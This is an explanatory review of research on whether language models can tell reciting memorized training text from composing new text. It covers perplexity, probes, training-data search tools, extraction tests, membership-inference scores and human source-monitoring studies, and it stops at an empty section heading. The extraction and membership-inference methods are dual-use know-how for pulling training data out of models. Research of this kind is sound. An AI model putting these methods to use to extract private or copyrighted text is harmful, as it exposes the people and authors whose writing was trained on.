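# Can language models tell when they are reciting rather than composing?

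## What it would mean for a model to know it is reciting

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing, after which it can reproduce some passages word for word and also write text that appears nowhere in the collection. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that a useful model should do both, getting known facts exactly right and still putting together new sentences.

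Suppose a user types "Four score and seven years ago" and asks a model to go on. A capable model will continue with Abraham Lincoln's 1863 Gettysburg Address. The user then asks for a new speech in Lincoln's style for the opening of a bridge, and the model begins, "Nine years ago our neighbors drove the first pile into this river." Continuing the Address is recitation, which means output that reproduces a specific training passage, exactly or nearly so, because the model trained on it. The bridge speech is composition, which the model puts together without reproducing such a passage. A person who gave both speeches would usually know which was which. It is much less obvious that a model has comparable knowledge, because the same process produces both.

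### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the usual design. The model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100. Each layer recalculates every list and mixes in information from other tokens. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which generally holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. A separate rule then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling). The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

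A token's probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next, given the preceding text. After "Four score and seven years", nearly all the probability is on "ago". After "our neighbors drove the first", it is spread over "pile", "nail", "stake" and many others. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain memorization as a distribution so sharply peaked that one continuation dominates, as with a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. They gave the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B under greedy decoding. The model continued with the text of the first Harry Potter book, and the top token had very high probability at each step. Memorized text, in this sense, is training text that a model can reproduce, whether or not it is currently doing so.

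For a whole passage the probabilities multiply, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out. Fifty tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 8%. Fifty tokens at 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Because long passages always come out less probable than short ones, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model that corrects for length. If the model gave the n tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

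perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model has low perplexity on a text when it assigns high probability to each next token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain at every step, and 10 means that it was on average as uncertain as if it faced ten equally likely tokens. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports an average loss of 0.15 on famous speeches that the small open model Pythia 1B had memorized. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so this is a perplexity of about 1.16.

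The reader sees none of this, because the printed Address and bridge speech are both just strings of tokens. Once the decoding rule has picked the word "nation", the output is the same whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.99 or 0.05.

### Between the Address and the bridge speech

Recitation and composition are two ends of a range, and much real output falls between them. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address survives in several manuscripts that differ by a few words, so an exact copy of one is a near-copy of the others, and it would be odd to call only one of them recitation. Lemley and Cooper note that a model can concentrate its probability on a cluster of variants that differ in a comma or a small point of syntax. Memorization also comes in degrees. In Slonski's illustration, a model that has fully memorized "the information which you provide" gives the last word a probability close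 to 100%, while one that has slightly memorized it might give "provide" 80% and "supply" 10%.

Some text comes out exact although the model never memorized it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages that the Pythia models reproduce for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Many were texts that the training data contained over and over, such as software licenses and Bible verses. Others followed a template with only one sensible continuation, like a numbered list of codes that goes up by one each time. A model that has learned the pattern can produce such a sequence perfectly even if it never appeared in training. What remained were passages that the models had met only a few times and reproduced anyway. (Prashanth and colleagues keep the word "recitation" for the heavily duplicated texts. The definition above is wider and takes in the rare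 passages too.)

Stock phrases can also be mistaken for recitation. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages in its training data. For passages written after its training ended, which it cannot have memorized, the rate was about 1.8%. So roughly a quarter of the apparent recitation was just good guessing at ordinary prose. With fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing explains almost none of the apparent recitation at that length. Researchers therefore check suspected recitation against both the training text and comparable text from outside it.

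If the bridge speech ends with "of the people, by the people, for the people", the model has put a recited phrase in a composed speech, so neither "reciting" nor "composing" describes the whole speech. The question of whether a model is reciting makes more sense for a stretch of tokens than for an entire answer.

The word "because" in the definition excludes text that the model copies from the prompt. If a user pastes in the full Address and asks the model to repeat it, the output matches Lincoln's text only because the model copied what the user supplied. Cooper and colleagues tested this kind of request with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 new ones, and the model repeated both at the same rate.

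### Four questions that run together

The claim that a model "knows" it is reciting can mean several things, and people slide from one to another:

- Do the output probabilities differ between the Address and the bridge speech?
- Do the activations differ?
- Does the model use the difference in what it does?
- Can it report the difference truthfully?

A yes to any of these leaves the next one open.

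A model computes its probabilities from its activations, so a difference in probability always comes with some difference in activation. That difference need not mark recitation, because a model is also nearly certain of the next token when it counts upward or repeats a refrain. Slonski found activations in Pythia that track certainty in general. To find a signal more specific to recitation, Slonski included repetitions, recalled facts and simple patterns among the "not memorized" examples.

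Researchers do this kind of search with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. They run labeled examples through the model, record the activations at some layer and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. The probe is separate from the model and doesn't change how it works. Such detectors are commonly scored by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case (a token of the Address, say) above a random negative one (a token of the bridge speech). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high score shows that the detector can distinguish the two groups, but not which property distinguishes them.

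Slonski, who reported accuracy instead of AUC, found that a single neuron in layer 10 of Pythia 1B separated memorized from unmemorized tokens with 99% accuracy. One example compared the Gettysburg Address with a less famous speech. In a test relevant to the pasted Address, Slonski placed five exact copies of a memorized speech above it. The memorization probe's reading at the last layer fell from 98.6 to 40.8 on a scale of 100, while the reading of a second probe, for repetition, rose from 2.5 to 100. Because the speech itself hadn't changed, the shift in activations suggests that the model was arriving at the same words in a different way.

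Familiarity and membership in the training data are both easy to confuse with recitation. A familiarity signal is an internal trace indicating that a text or subject appeared in the model's training, and the bridge speech could trigger one just by mentioning Lincoln. Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Much of that data never reappears in a model's output, so a positive result does not make the current output recitation.

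Even if a probe can detect recitation in a model's activations, the model may not use that information. When Slonski put five memorized speeches before an unmemorized one, the probe's reading for the unmemorized speech in a middle layer jumped from 0.2 to 52, but the model's predictions hardly changed. The activations do affect the output, since Slonski also reports suppressing memorization by subtracting the probe's direction from them. But helping to produce the next memorized word is a limited use of the information. A reader would care more about whether the model could use it to put Lincoln's sentences in quotation marks, name him, or stop reciting.

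In a commercial product, even that behavior may not come from the model. Lemley and Cooper explain that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude generally surround the model with other components, including output filters. If a chatbot breaks off in the middle of a song lyric, a filter that compares its output with a list may have stopped it, in which case we learn nothing about the model.

It is just as uncertain whether a model that acts on the difference between reciting and composing can also report it truthfully. A self-report is what a model says about its own processing or the origin of its output. A model might reliably put the Gettysburg Address in quotation marks and still confabulate when asked why, giving a plausible explanation that isn't based on its actual processing, with no intent to deceive. Even a true report may not show introspection. Asked where "Four score and seven years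 ago" comes from, a model can answer "Lincoln" because the line is famous, and another model that had no part in writing the output would give the same answer. A self-report is introspection only if the internal state it describes caused it, which experimenters have to test separately. One sign of introspection would be privileged access, which means that the model learns something about its own states that an outside observer could not learn with the same amount of computation or less.

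### During the writing or afterwards

A signal present while the model produces the Address differs from a judgment it makes by looking back over the finished text. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, show that a model's ability to identify its own words can depend heavily on looking back. They gave six open models pairs of words in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. The models then had to judge which words were their own. When the word they had just produced was still in view, they identified their own words 100% of the time, which Ranjan and colleagues attribute to simple retrieval from the conversation. When the questions came only after a whole block of pairs, accuracy fell to about 48% on the models' own words and was 66% on the user's, where chance is 50%.

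The model got a perfect score by reading the conversation, so the score isn't evidence that it has an internal signal marking text as its own. The task is also a different and easier one than telling recitation from composition. Both the Address and the bridge speech would count as the model's own output, and rereading the conversation doesn't show which of them came from the training data.

When a model judges afterwards whether it was reciting, it can draw on more than the words it produced. In a model that writes left to right, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the model recites a speech and the user asks about it one turn later, the activations from the recitation are still available, or come out the same if recomputed, and later layers can use them. If the user instead pastes the speech into a new conversation, the activations change because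 the preceding text is different.

### The human comparison

Psychologists have for decades studied how people work out where a memory came from, a related problem called source monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) laid out the framework that most later work follows. According to this framework, memories carry no label that names their source. People infer the source from features of the memory, as *Monitoring what is real* explains. For example, a news story remembered with a voice and no pictures probably came from the radio.

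The inference can fail, and one result is cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in which people present someone else's idea as their own without remembering that they had encountered it. In Brown and Murphy's 1989 experiment, groups of four students took turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own items, and finally to think of new ones. According to an account quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students plagiarized at least once when recalling their own items and 70% when producing new ones. The share of responses that were plagiarized was far lower, about 9% in the task of producing new items, according to Elliman's *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (2009). Hollins, Lange and colleagues caution in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that the students had to recall a fixed number of items, so some may have filled the gaps with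 answers they knew were not theirs. Later experiments without that requirement also found unconscious plagiarism. In one that Elliman describes, a cash reward for avoiding plagiarism barely reduced it, and no participant earned the reward.

People also get cues while they work, and these can mislead them. Preston and Wegner had pairs of participants take turns solving anagrams while exerting themselves on something unrelated, such as squeezing a handgrip. Participants claimed their partner's answers more often when they felt high effort that eased as the solution appeared. They seem to have mistaken the unrelated effort for the effort of solving the anagram.

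The comparison shows that a speaker can be sincere, confident and wrong about where words came from, so a model's confident denial that it is reciting would prove little. But the comparison has limits. A person who half-remembers the Address may also remember a classroom or a teacher's voice. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and researchers generally cannot identify which weights hold a given passage, let alone find a record of when the model learned it. The human distinction between one's own ideas and other people's also doesn't carry over neatly, because the model learned to write its bridge speech from other people's writing too. Effort is also a poor guide, because a standard model sends every token through the same stack of layers, and a word of Lincoln's takes about as much arithmetic as a word about the bridge.

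## How recited text is identified, and how common it is

To check a model's claim that it composed a sentence itself, a researcher needs evidence from outside the model about whether the sentence was recited. The sentence alone isn't enough to tell, as McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) pointed out about an earlier generation of models in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* The model's probabilities are also a poor source of labels if the researcher is studying whether those probabilities reveal recitation, because the reasoning would be circular. Researchers therefore search the training data for the text, or test how a model behaves when it hasn't been trained on that text.

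Mistakes in the labels carry over into any later work that relies on those labels. If a study counts every stock phrase as recited, a probe trained on its labels may learn to detect stock phrases.

### Searching the training data

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools index the data in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes the usual index, a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection, ordered by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary orders words. All copies of "four score and seven years ago" are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for five trillion tokens. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025)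 uses a compressed index intended for even larger collections.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used such an index to check a chatbot's answers against everything its model trained on, which for OLMo 2 32B is about 4.6 trillion tokens. If the answer were the bridge speech, the tool would work as follows:

1. **Find the longest matches.** For each token of the speech, the tool looks up the longest stretch starting there that appears word for word in the training data. It then drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence or start or stop in the middle of a word. One lookup per token is enough, because the longest match always sits next to the place in the sorted list where the rest of the speech would go.
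2. **Discard the common ones.** The tool multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of output. This favors long matches and unusual words. "Nine years ago" would probably go, and "of the people, by the people, for the people" would probably stay.
3. **Retrieve the documents.** For each remaining match, the tool fetches up to ten training documents that contain it.
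4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping matches and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It puts first the documents whose wording best fits the whole conversation.

All this takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of some 450 tokens.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) introduces a version called SimpleTrace for checking outputs in bulk. It lets matches run across sentence ends, so that code and lists stay whole, and ignores matches shorter than four tokens. It joins overlapping matches only if the joined text occurs in the training data. Without that check, a tool can highlight a long passage that no training document contains. In a test with 360 excerpts from the training data, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time.

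A match does not show why the model wrote the words, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of an output. Short matches are also nearly unavoidable. Barmina and colleagues removed any of their own test sentences that occurred whole in the training data, then ran the rest through the search. The longest match in each sentence still averaged between 6.5 and 8 tokens.

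Exact search can also miss copying. Renaming the variables in a copied program breaks one long match into many short ones that numerous files share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on renamed snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Exact search misses paraphrases too, and it needs the complete training data, which the companies behind the most widely used models don't publish.

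### What counts as memorized

Many researchers prompt a model with the opening of a training passage rather than examine its free-running output. They call the passage extractable if the model continues with the exact next words. The result depends on the opening they choose, and the test only detects copying from that passage. When Barmina and colleagues gave three models the first 50 tokens of training documents, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs matched the document's next 50 tokens. But 9.0% to 13.6% contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the training data, so most of the long copying came from other documents.

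How common recitation is also depends on how many tries the model gets. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and on a newer book by the same author, which was not. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book were more probable than anything original in the newer one, which is evidence that the model had memorized them. But only 12.3% of the older book was covered by passages likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, so a model can evidently hold traces of much text that it will almost never recite. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable" for text that passes both tests.

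Neither a match nor a successful completion shows that the model produced the text because it trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, tackled that "because" directly by comparing models that had trained on a document x with models that had not:

memorization of x = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

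For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Roughly 100 models had therefore trained on any given document, and 300 hadn't. The document's score is the first group's average accuracy on it minus the second group's, where accuracy is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly given the real text up to that point. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A notice about new stock options scored 0.04, because the models that hadn't trained on it had trained on almost identical notices.

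By this measure the Gettysburg Address would probably score close to zero, even though a model that continues it is clearly reciting. Removing one web page that contains the Address leaves all the other copies in the training data, so the model would learn it anyway. To apply the measure to famous texts, an experimenter has to remove every copy.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce exactly from the first. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, yielded about 152,000 such passages. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

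Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random few of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one, different enough that the filter had missed them. When they instead deleted any stretch of data that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the survivors fell to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no passage that a model had re-created by creative means. If reproducing a passage learned from near-copies counts as recitation, much of the 40% was still recitation. Cooper and colleagues object on similar grounds to treating such results as evidence against extraction tests.

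A second experiment shows a more serious problem with exact search. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to be in their models' original training data and produced 2,000 garbled versions of each, for instance by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After a little further training on the garbled versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals exactly. Searching that further training data for a long exact match would find nothing, even though the model learned the text from it. So failing to find a match is weaker evidence that a model composed a text than finding a long match is that it recited one.

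Retraining large models takes too much compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) tests whether an ending is probable only after its own opening or after unrelated openings too. "John Doe" is a likely ending for "The murder was committed by" because it is a common placeholder name, so a model can predict it without remembering any particular sentence. The paper's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the retraining measure on 50 passages. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that would count as memorized under the usual test did not count as memorized under the new one.

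The 90% comes from four-token names, which are easy to guess, so it is weak evidence about long quotations. Stronger evidence comes from a set of 50-token endings, each of which appeared only once with its opening in the training data. Around 40% of those passages failed. Appearing only once doesn't seem to guarantee that the copy was necessary for a model to produce the ending. The Address should pass this test easily, since its sentences are unlikely after almost any opening except their own.

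### Six copies or more

Prashanth and colleagues use simple rules to sort the passages that a model reproduces exactly. They use "recitation" more narrowly, for passages with at least six duplicates in the training collection. They call passages that repeat a short unit or count upward "reconstruction", and all others "recollection".

Prashanth and colleagues arrived at the threshold of six duplicates by comparing the perplexity of passages that Pythia 12B reproduced with that of passages it did not, separately for each number of duplicates. The difference was largest at six duplicates and almost vanished for passages with a great many copies. Low perplexity is therefore a good sign that a model has memorized a rare passage but a poor sign for a much-duplicated one, presumably because text such as a software license is easy to predict whether or not the model gets every token right. Six did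 at least as well as the other small thresholds they tried, but it comes from one model and one collection, so it is best treated as a working rule.

Heavily copied text made up most of what every Pythia model reproduced. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats part of the deletion experiment with a small OLMo model, also found many licenses and other boilerplate among the memorized passages. But the share of rare passages grew with model size, from 4.5% of reproduced text in the smallest Pythia model to 11.3% in the largest. Many of these rare passages were legal or religious texts. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the small differences between versions, such as the wording of one translation.

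For research on self-knowledge, the kinds of text that models recite matter as much as the amount. A detector could score well on a typical set of memorized passages by recognizing licenses, but might miss a paragraph from an obscure novel.

### Recitation when nobody asks for it

Extraction tests try to make a model recite. Someone who asks for a tutorial or a short story usually wants new text, and may pass on the answer as original. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how often such users get existing text. They gave 3,696 everyday writing requests, covering 15 tasks, to chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Because the training data was secret, they compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted every character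 in an exact match of at least 50 characters, excluding any text the model could have copied from the request.

Such matches made up between 7% and 15% of the models' text. Gemini had the lowest rate, which may be partly due to a filter. Google's service sometimes returned a recitation error instead of an answer, and Aerni and colleagues excluded these errors. Rates were similar in two large sets of real conversations with older models. The true overlap with the training data was probably higher, because the web text was incomplete and ended in 2022.

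Expository writing, which explains or informs, had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing in every model, and up to ten times as much in some. Overlap averaged over 27% in encyclopedia articles, while half the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum had no match. Some of this gap must come from the subject matter, because there are fewer ways to explain how to change a tire than to tell a story. But when the models wrote news articles, overlap was almost twice as high for events from before their training ended as for later ones. News style is much the same for both, so memorized text probably accounts for a good part of that difference.

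Human writing of the same kinds overlapped much less with the web. Aerni and colleagues measured this using stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. The median overlap was zero for all three, but the average for film reviews was over 7% because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

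McCoy and colleagues had found something different in 2021. Their models, the largest of which was GPT-2, repeated more short phrases than human writers did but fewer sequences longer than six words, although GPT-2 occasionally reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. The choice of human text may explain much of the disagreement. McCoy and colleagues took theirs from the same collections as the training data, and such collections contain repeated text. One had 159 articles about a single annual boat race, many with the same sentences.

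A 50-character match is also weak evidence of recitation. It is only about ten words long, and Aerni and colleagues found that many of the matches were phrases anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", though others appeared on only a handful of web pages. Longer matches are stronger evidence but much rarer. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. For six of nine models, the longest match contained code.

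Aerni and colleagues also tried telling the models not to reproduce existing text. The overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for Llama 3.1, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models, but some answers still contained matches of 600 to 700 characters. The drop could mean that a model can notice when it is reciting and stop. It could equally come from a general shift toward less conventional wording, which would remove stock phrases but leave long quotations intact.

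### The propensity study

Barmina and colleagues used three models whose developers had published the complete training data, so they could search all of it. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and comes from a different developer. All three are base models, which have not been further trained to act as chat assistants.

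The question was how often a model recites without a push, compared with how often it does when given the start of a training document. There were five kinds of input:

- no prompt at all
- a single common word, such as "The"
- a generic prompt, which was an everyday sentence from a public collection
- a specific prompt, which was a sentence close in subject to the training data but from a source outside it, such as a newer Wikipedia article
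- the first 50 tokens of a training document

Barmina and colleagues removed every generic or specific sentence that appeared in full in the training data. They collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each model, collection and kind of input, and traced them with SimpleTrace. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data.

| Model and collection searched | No prompt | One word | Generic | Specific | Training opening |
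|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 3, mostly web text | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

The models rarely recited at length after an ordinary sentence. They did so two to seven times as often after a sentence closer to the training data, sometimes because it led into the boilerplate of its genre, such as an open-access license after a line of academic prose. With no prompt, they recited about as much as they did after an opening from the training data, or more. The exception was DFM Decoder on English, mainly because it wrote in Danish when it had no prompt.

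OLMo 3's rate of 41.4% is high partly because about 82% of its unprompted outputs looked like code, and many were stock coding exercises. Among outputs that didn't look like code, the rate was 8.7%. Boilerplate doesn't account for every match, though. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, the long match began with 50 tokens that occur only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of outputs when the model was given the opening of a training text.

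These percentages can't be compared with the 7% to 15% that Aerni and colleagues found. Their figure is a share of all the text and uses a threshold of 50 characters, while the threshold here is 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. Barmina and colleagues also didn't test the effect of chat training, which might raise or lower the rate, or requests that name a book or an author without quoting anything, which real users often make.

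A recitation rate of around 1% for everyday prompts affects how far a warning can be trusted, whether it comes from a detector or from the model itself. If 100 of 10,000 outputs contained a long recitation, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag 90 recitations and 495 compositions, so about 85% of its warnings would be false.

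## What the model's own probabilities reveal

A detector of recitation would need the least extra computation if it used the probabilities that a model already gives to each token. Training changes the weights to make the training text more probable, so a model should find that text easier to predict than similar text it wasn't trained on.

Straight after training, the difference between seen and new text is easy to measure. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 open models once on each of 600 sentences from recent blog posts, then paired each sentence with a new one. In nearly every pair, the training sentence had the lower loss, even when the new one differed only by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". One exposure also made strings of random words from *Moby Dick* more probable than ordinary sentences outside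 the training set.

Reciting took more exposures, with most models needing three before they could complete the blog sentences from their first halves. When Orhan then trained one model on news stories, its ability to complete the blog sentences fell sharply within ten updates, while the difference in loss lasted much longer. These conditions were favorable, since Orhan tuned the training settings to maximize memory and each test supplied a fair comparison sentence. A detector usually has only one text, and has to distinguish whether the loss is low because the model remembers the text or because the text is easy to predict.

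### Six ways to score a text

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Most other scores are meant to correct for some reason other than memory that a text might be easy to predict. The first five formulas below come from Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, and the last comes from *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026). In these formulas, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, and L(x) is the average loss on text x.

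| Score | Formula | What it tries to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | L(x) = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | Nothing |
| zlib ratio | L(x) / zlib(x) | Repetitiveness |
| Reference model | L(x) − L(x) under another model | Ease for models in general |
| Altered copies | L(x) − average L over altered copies of x | Ease of the subject and style |
| Min-K% | Average of −log pᵢ over the k% least probable tokens | Tokens that are easy in any text |
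| Min-K%++ | Average of (log pᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ over the lowest-scoring k% of tokens | The model's general certainty at each position |

A low score points to training text, except for Min-K%++, where a high one does.

zlib is a standard compression program, and zlib(x) is the size of the compressed text. A page that repeats one line a hundred times has a very low loss but also compresses to almost nothing, so the division makes it look less suspicious.

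The reference model should have been trained on similar data that did not include the text in question. If it and the model being tested both assign a text high probability, the text is probably just predictable. Such a reference model is hard to find because developers collect much the same web pages. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly.

To make altered copies, another program replaces a few words of a passage with plausible substitutes. If "our fathers brought forth" becomes "our fathers created", a model that has only learned Lincoln's style should assign both versions about the same probability, while one that has memorized the Gettysburg Address should assign the original a much higher one.

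Min-K% scores a text using only its least probable tokens. New text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probability, such as "pile" in the bridge speech, and memorized text should contain fewer. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the score, found that k = 20 worked best, so the score for a 200-token text comes from its 40 least probable tokens.

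Min-K%++ also takes account of the alternatives at each position. μᵢ is the average log probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions at that point, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of those log probabilities. A token scores higher when the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely alternatives. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 1.0 if 50 other tokens share the other half equally, but only about 0.5 if there are two alternatives with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1.

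Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that most memorization scores test whether a model gives a text more probability than some reference would, so the choice of reference decides what counts as memorization. Plain loss in effect compares the model with random guessing, so it counts everything the model has learned about English as memorization. Using another language model as the reference excludes ordinary English from the score. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a model trained on the other half of the same data, which excludes whatever the two halves have in common.

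### Equal perplexity, different causes

Perplexity alone can't show whether a model is reciting or composing. Suppose a model continues a well-known software license, "to any person obtaining a copy of this", with "software and associated documentation files". It also writes a new sentence about a bridge, "The county expects it to open by", and ends it with "the end of the year". Suppose also that each ending is five tokens long and every token has a probability of 0.95. Both endings then have a perplexity of about 1.05 and a joint probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Min-K% can't separate them either, because no token is less probable than the rest.

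The prior-aware ratio of Tiwari and colleagues brings in a further number:

ratio = P(suffix given prefix) / P(suffix)

The prefix is the opening and the suffix is the ending. To estimate P(suffix), Tiwari and colleagues put each of 5,000 randomly chosen training passages in front of the suffix and average the probabilities that the model gives it. Suppose the average is 1 in 10,000 for "the end of the year", which fits after many openings, and 1 in 10 million for the license wording, which fits after very few.

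| Invented example | P(suffix given prefix) | P(suffix) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| License clause | 0.77 | 0.0000001 | 7,700,000 |
| New sentence | 0.77 | 0.0001 | 7,700 |

The license wording depends on its own opening a thousand times more strongly. To decide whether a model is reciting a suffix, Tiwari and colleagues compare the suffix's ratio with a cutoff, which is the average ratio for suffixes they know to be easy to predict. They compute a separate cutoff for each model. The suffix must also have a probability of at least 1% after its own prefix if it is four tokens long, or at least 0.01% if it is fifty.

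Many supposedly memorized passages fail this test, as the previous section described. More passages passed in larger models, but they made up a smaller share of all the passages those models could reproduce. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly produce exact training text by generalizing from common or similar text.

The ratio can understate recitation when a text is copied very widely. Suppose one in every 1,000 training passages led into the license clause. P(suffix) would then be at least 0.00077, and the ratio could not exceed 1,000. The clause would score lower than the bridge sentence even though the model was reciting the clause. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that boilerplate in the data lowers the ratio.

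A high ratio doesn't prove memory either, because it shows only that the suffix depends on this particular prefix, which is also true when the model counts upward or copies a name from a few lines earlier. The highest-scoring example that Tiwari and colleagues list ends in "South Atlantic Sea Zone", and the prefix already contains "Sea Zone". A web search for the whole sequence returned just one result, so the rest may well have come from memory, but the ratio can't separate memory from copying.

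### Confident text that matches nothing

If confidence were a reliable sign of recitation, the passages a model writes most confidently would appear in its training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested this with Pythia 6.9B in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*. They took short quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects and had the model continue each one five times, producing 800 outputs. They then found runs of text in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9, split these into overlapping six-token windows, and searched the training data for each window.

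Of 4,701 windows, only 41% had an exact match.

| Topic | Windows | Matched | Matched, but fewer than 50 times | Repeated part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 24% | 32% |
| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 17% | 15% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% | about 20% | 21% |

The high figure for drugs comes mostly from phrases that occur 50 times or more. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this to long drug names and the large amount of biomedical literature in the data. Much of the confidence on other topics seems to have come from the prompt, since about three in ten windows on cryptography and genetics repeated part of the prompt.

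The true match rate may be higher than 41%, because Pythia and the search index split text into tokens differently and the search could miss a phrase that was in the training data. The effect may be large, since six tokens is very short. Barmina and colleagues found that even sentences that weren't in the training data usually shared a stretch of about that length with it. This also makes a match in this study weak evidence of recitation.

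The 0.9 cutoff is also less strict than it looks, because Wuhrmann and colleagues measured probabilities after applying a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. If a token has only one rival, a probability of 0.9 at that temperature corresponds to about 0.82 before the temperature was applied.

Even so, one comparison within the study is hard to explain if confidence tracks recitation. On the genetics prompts, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of confident windows from 1,337 to 8,787, partly because the model repeated itself more, but the share with a match fell only from 36% to 33%. Without a match rate for the unconfident windows, we can't tell from the 41% whether confident text matches more often than unconfident text from the same outputs.

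### Why published scores disagree

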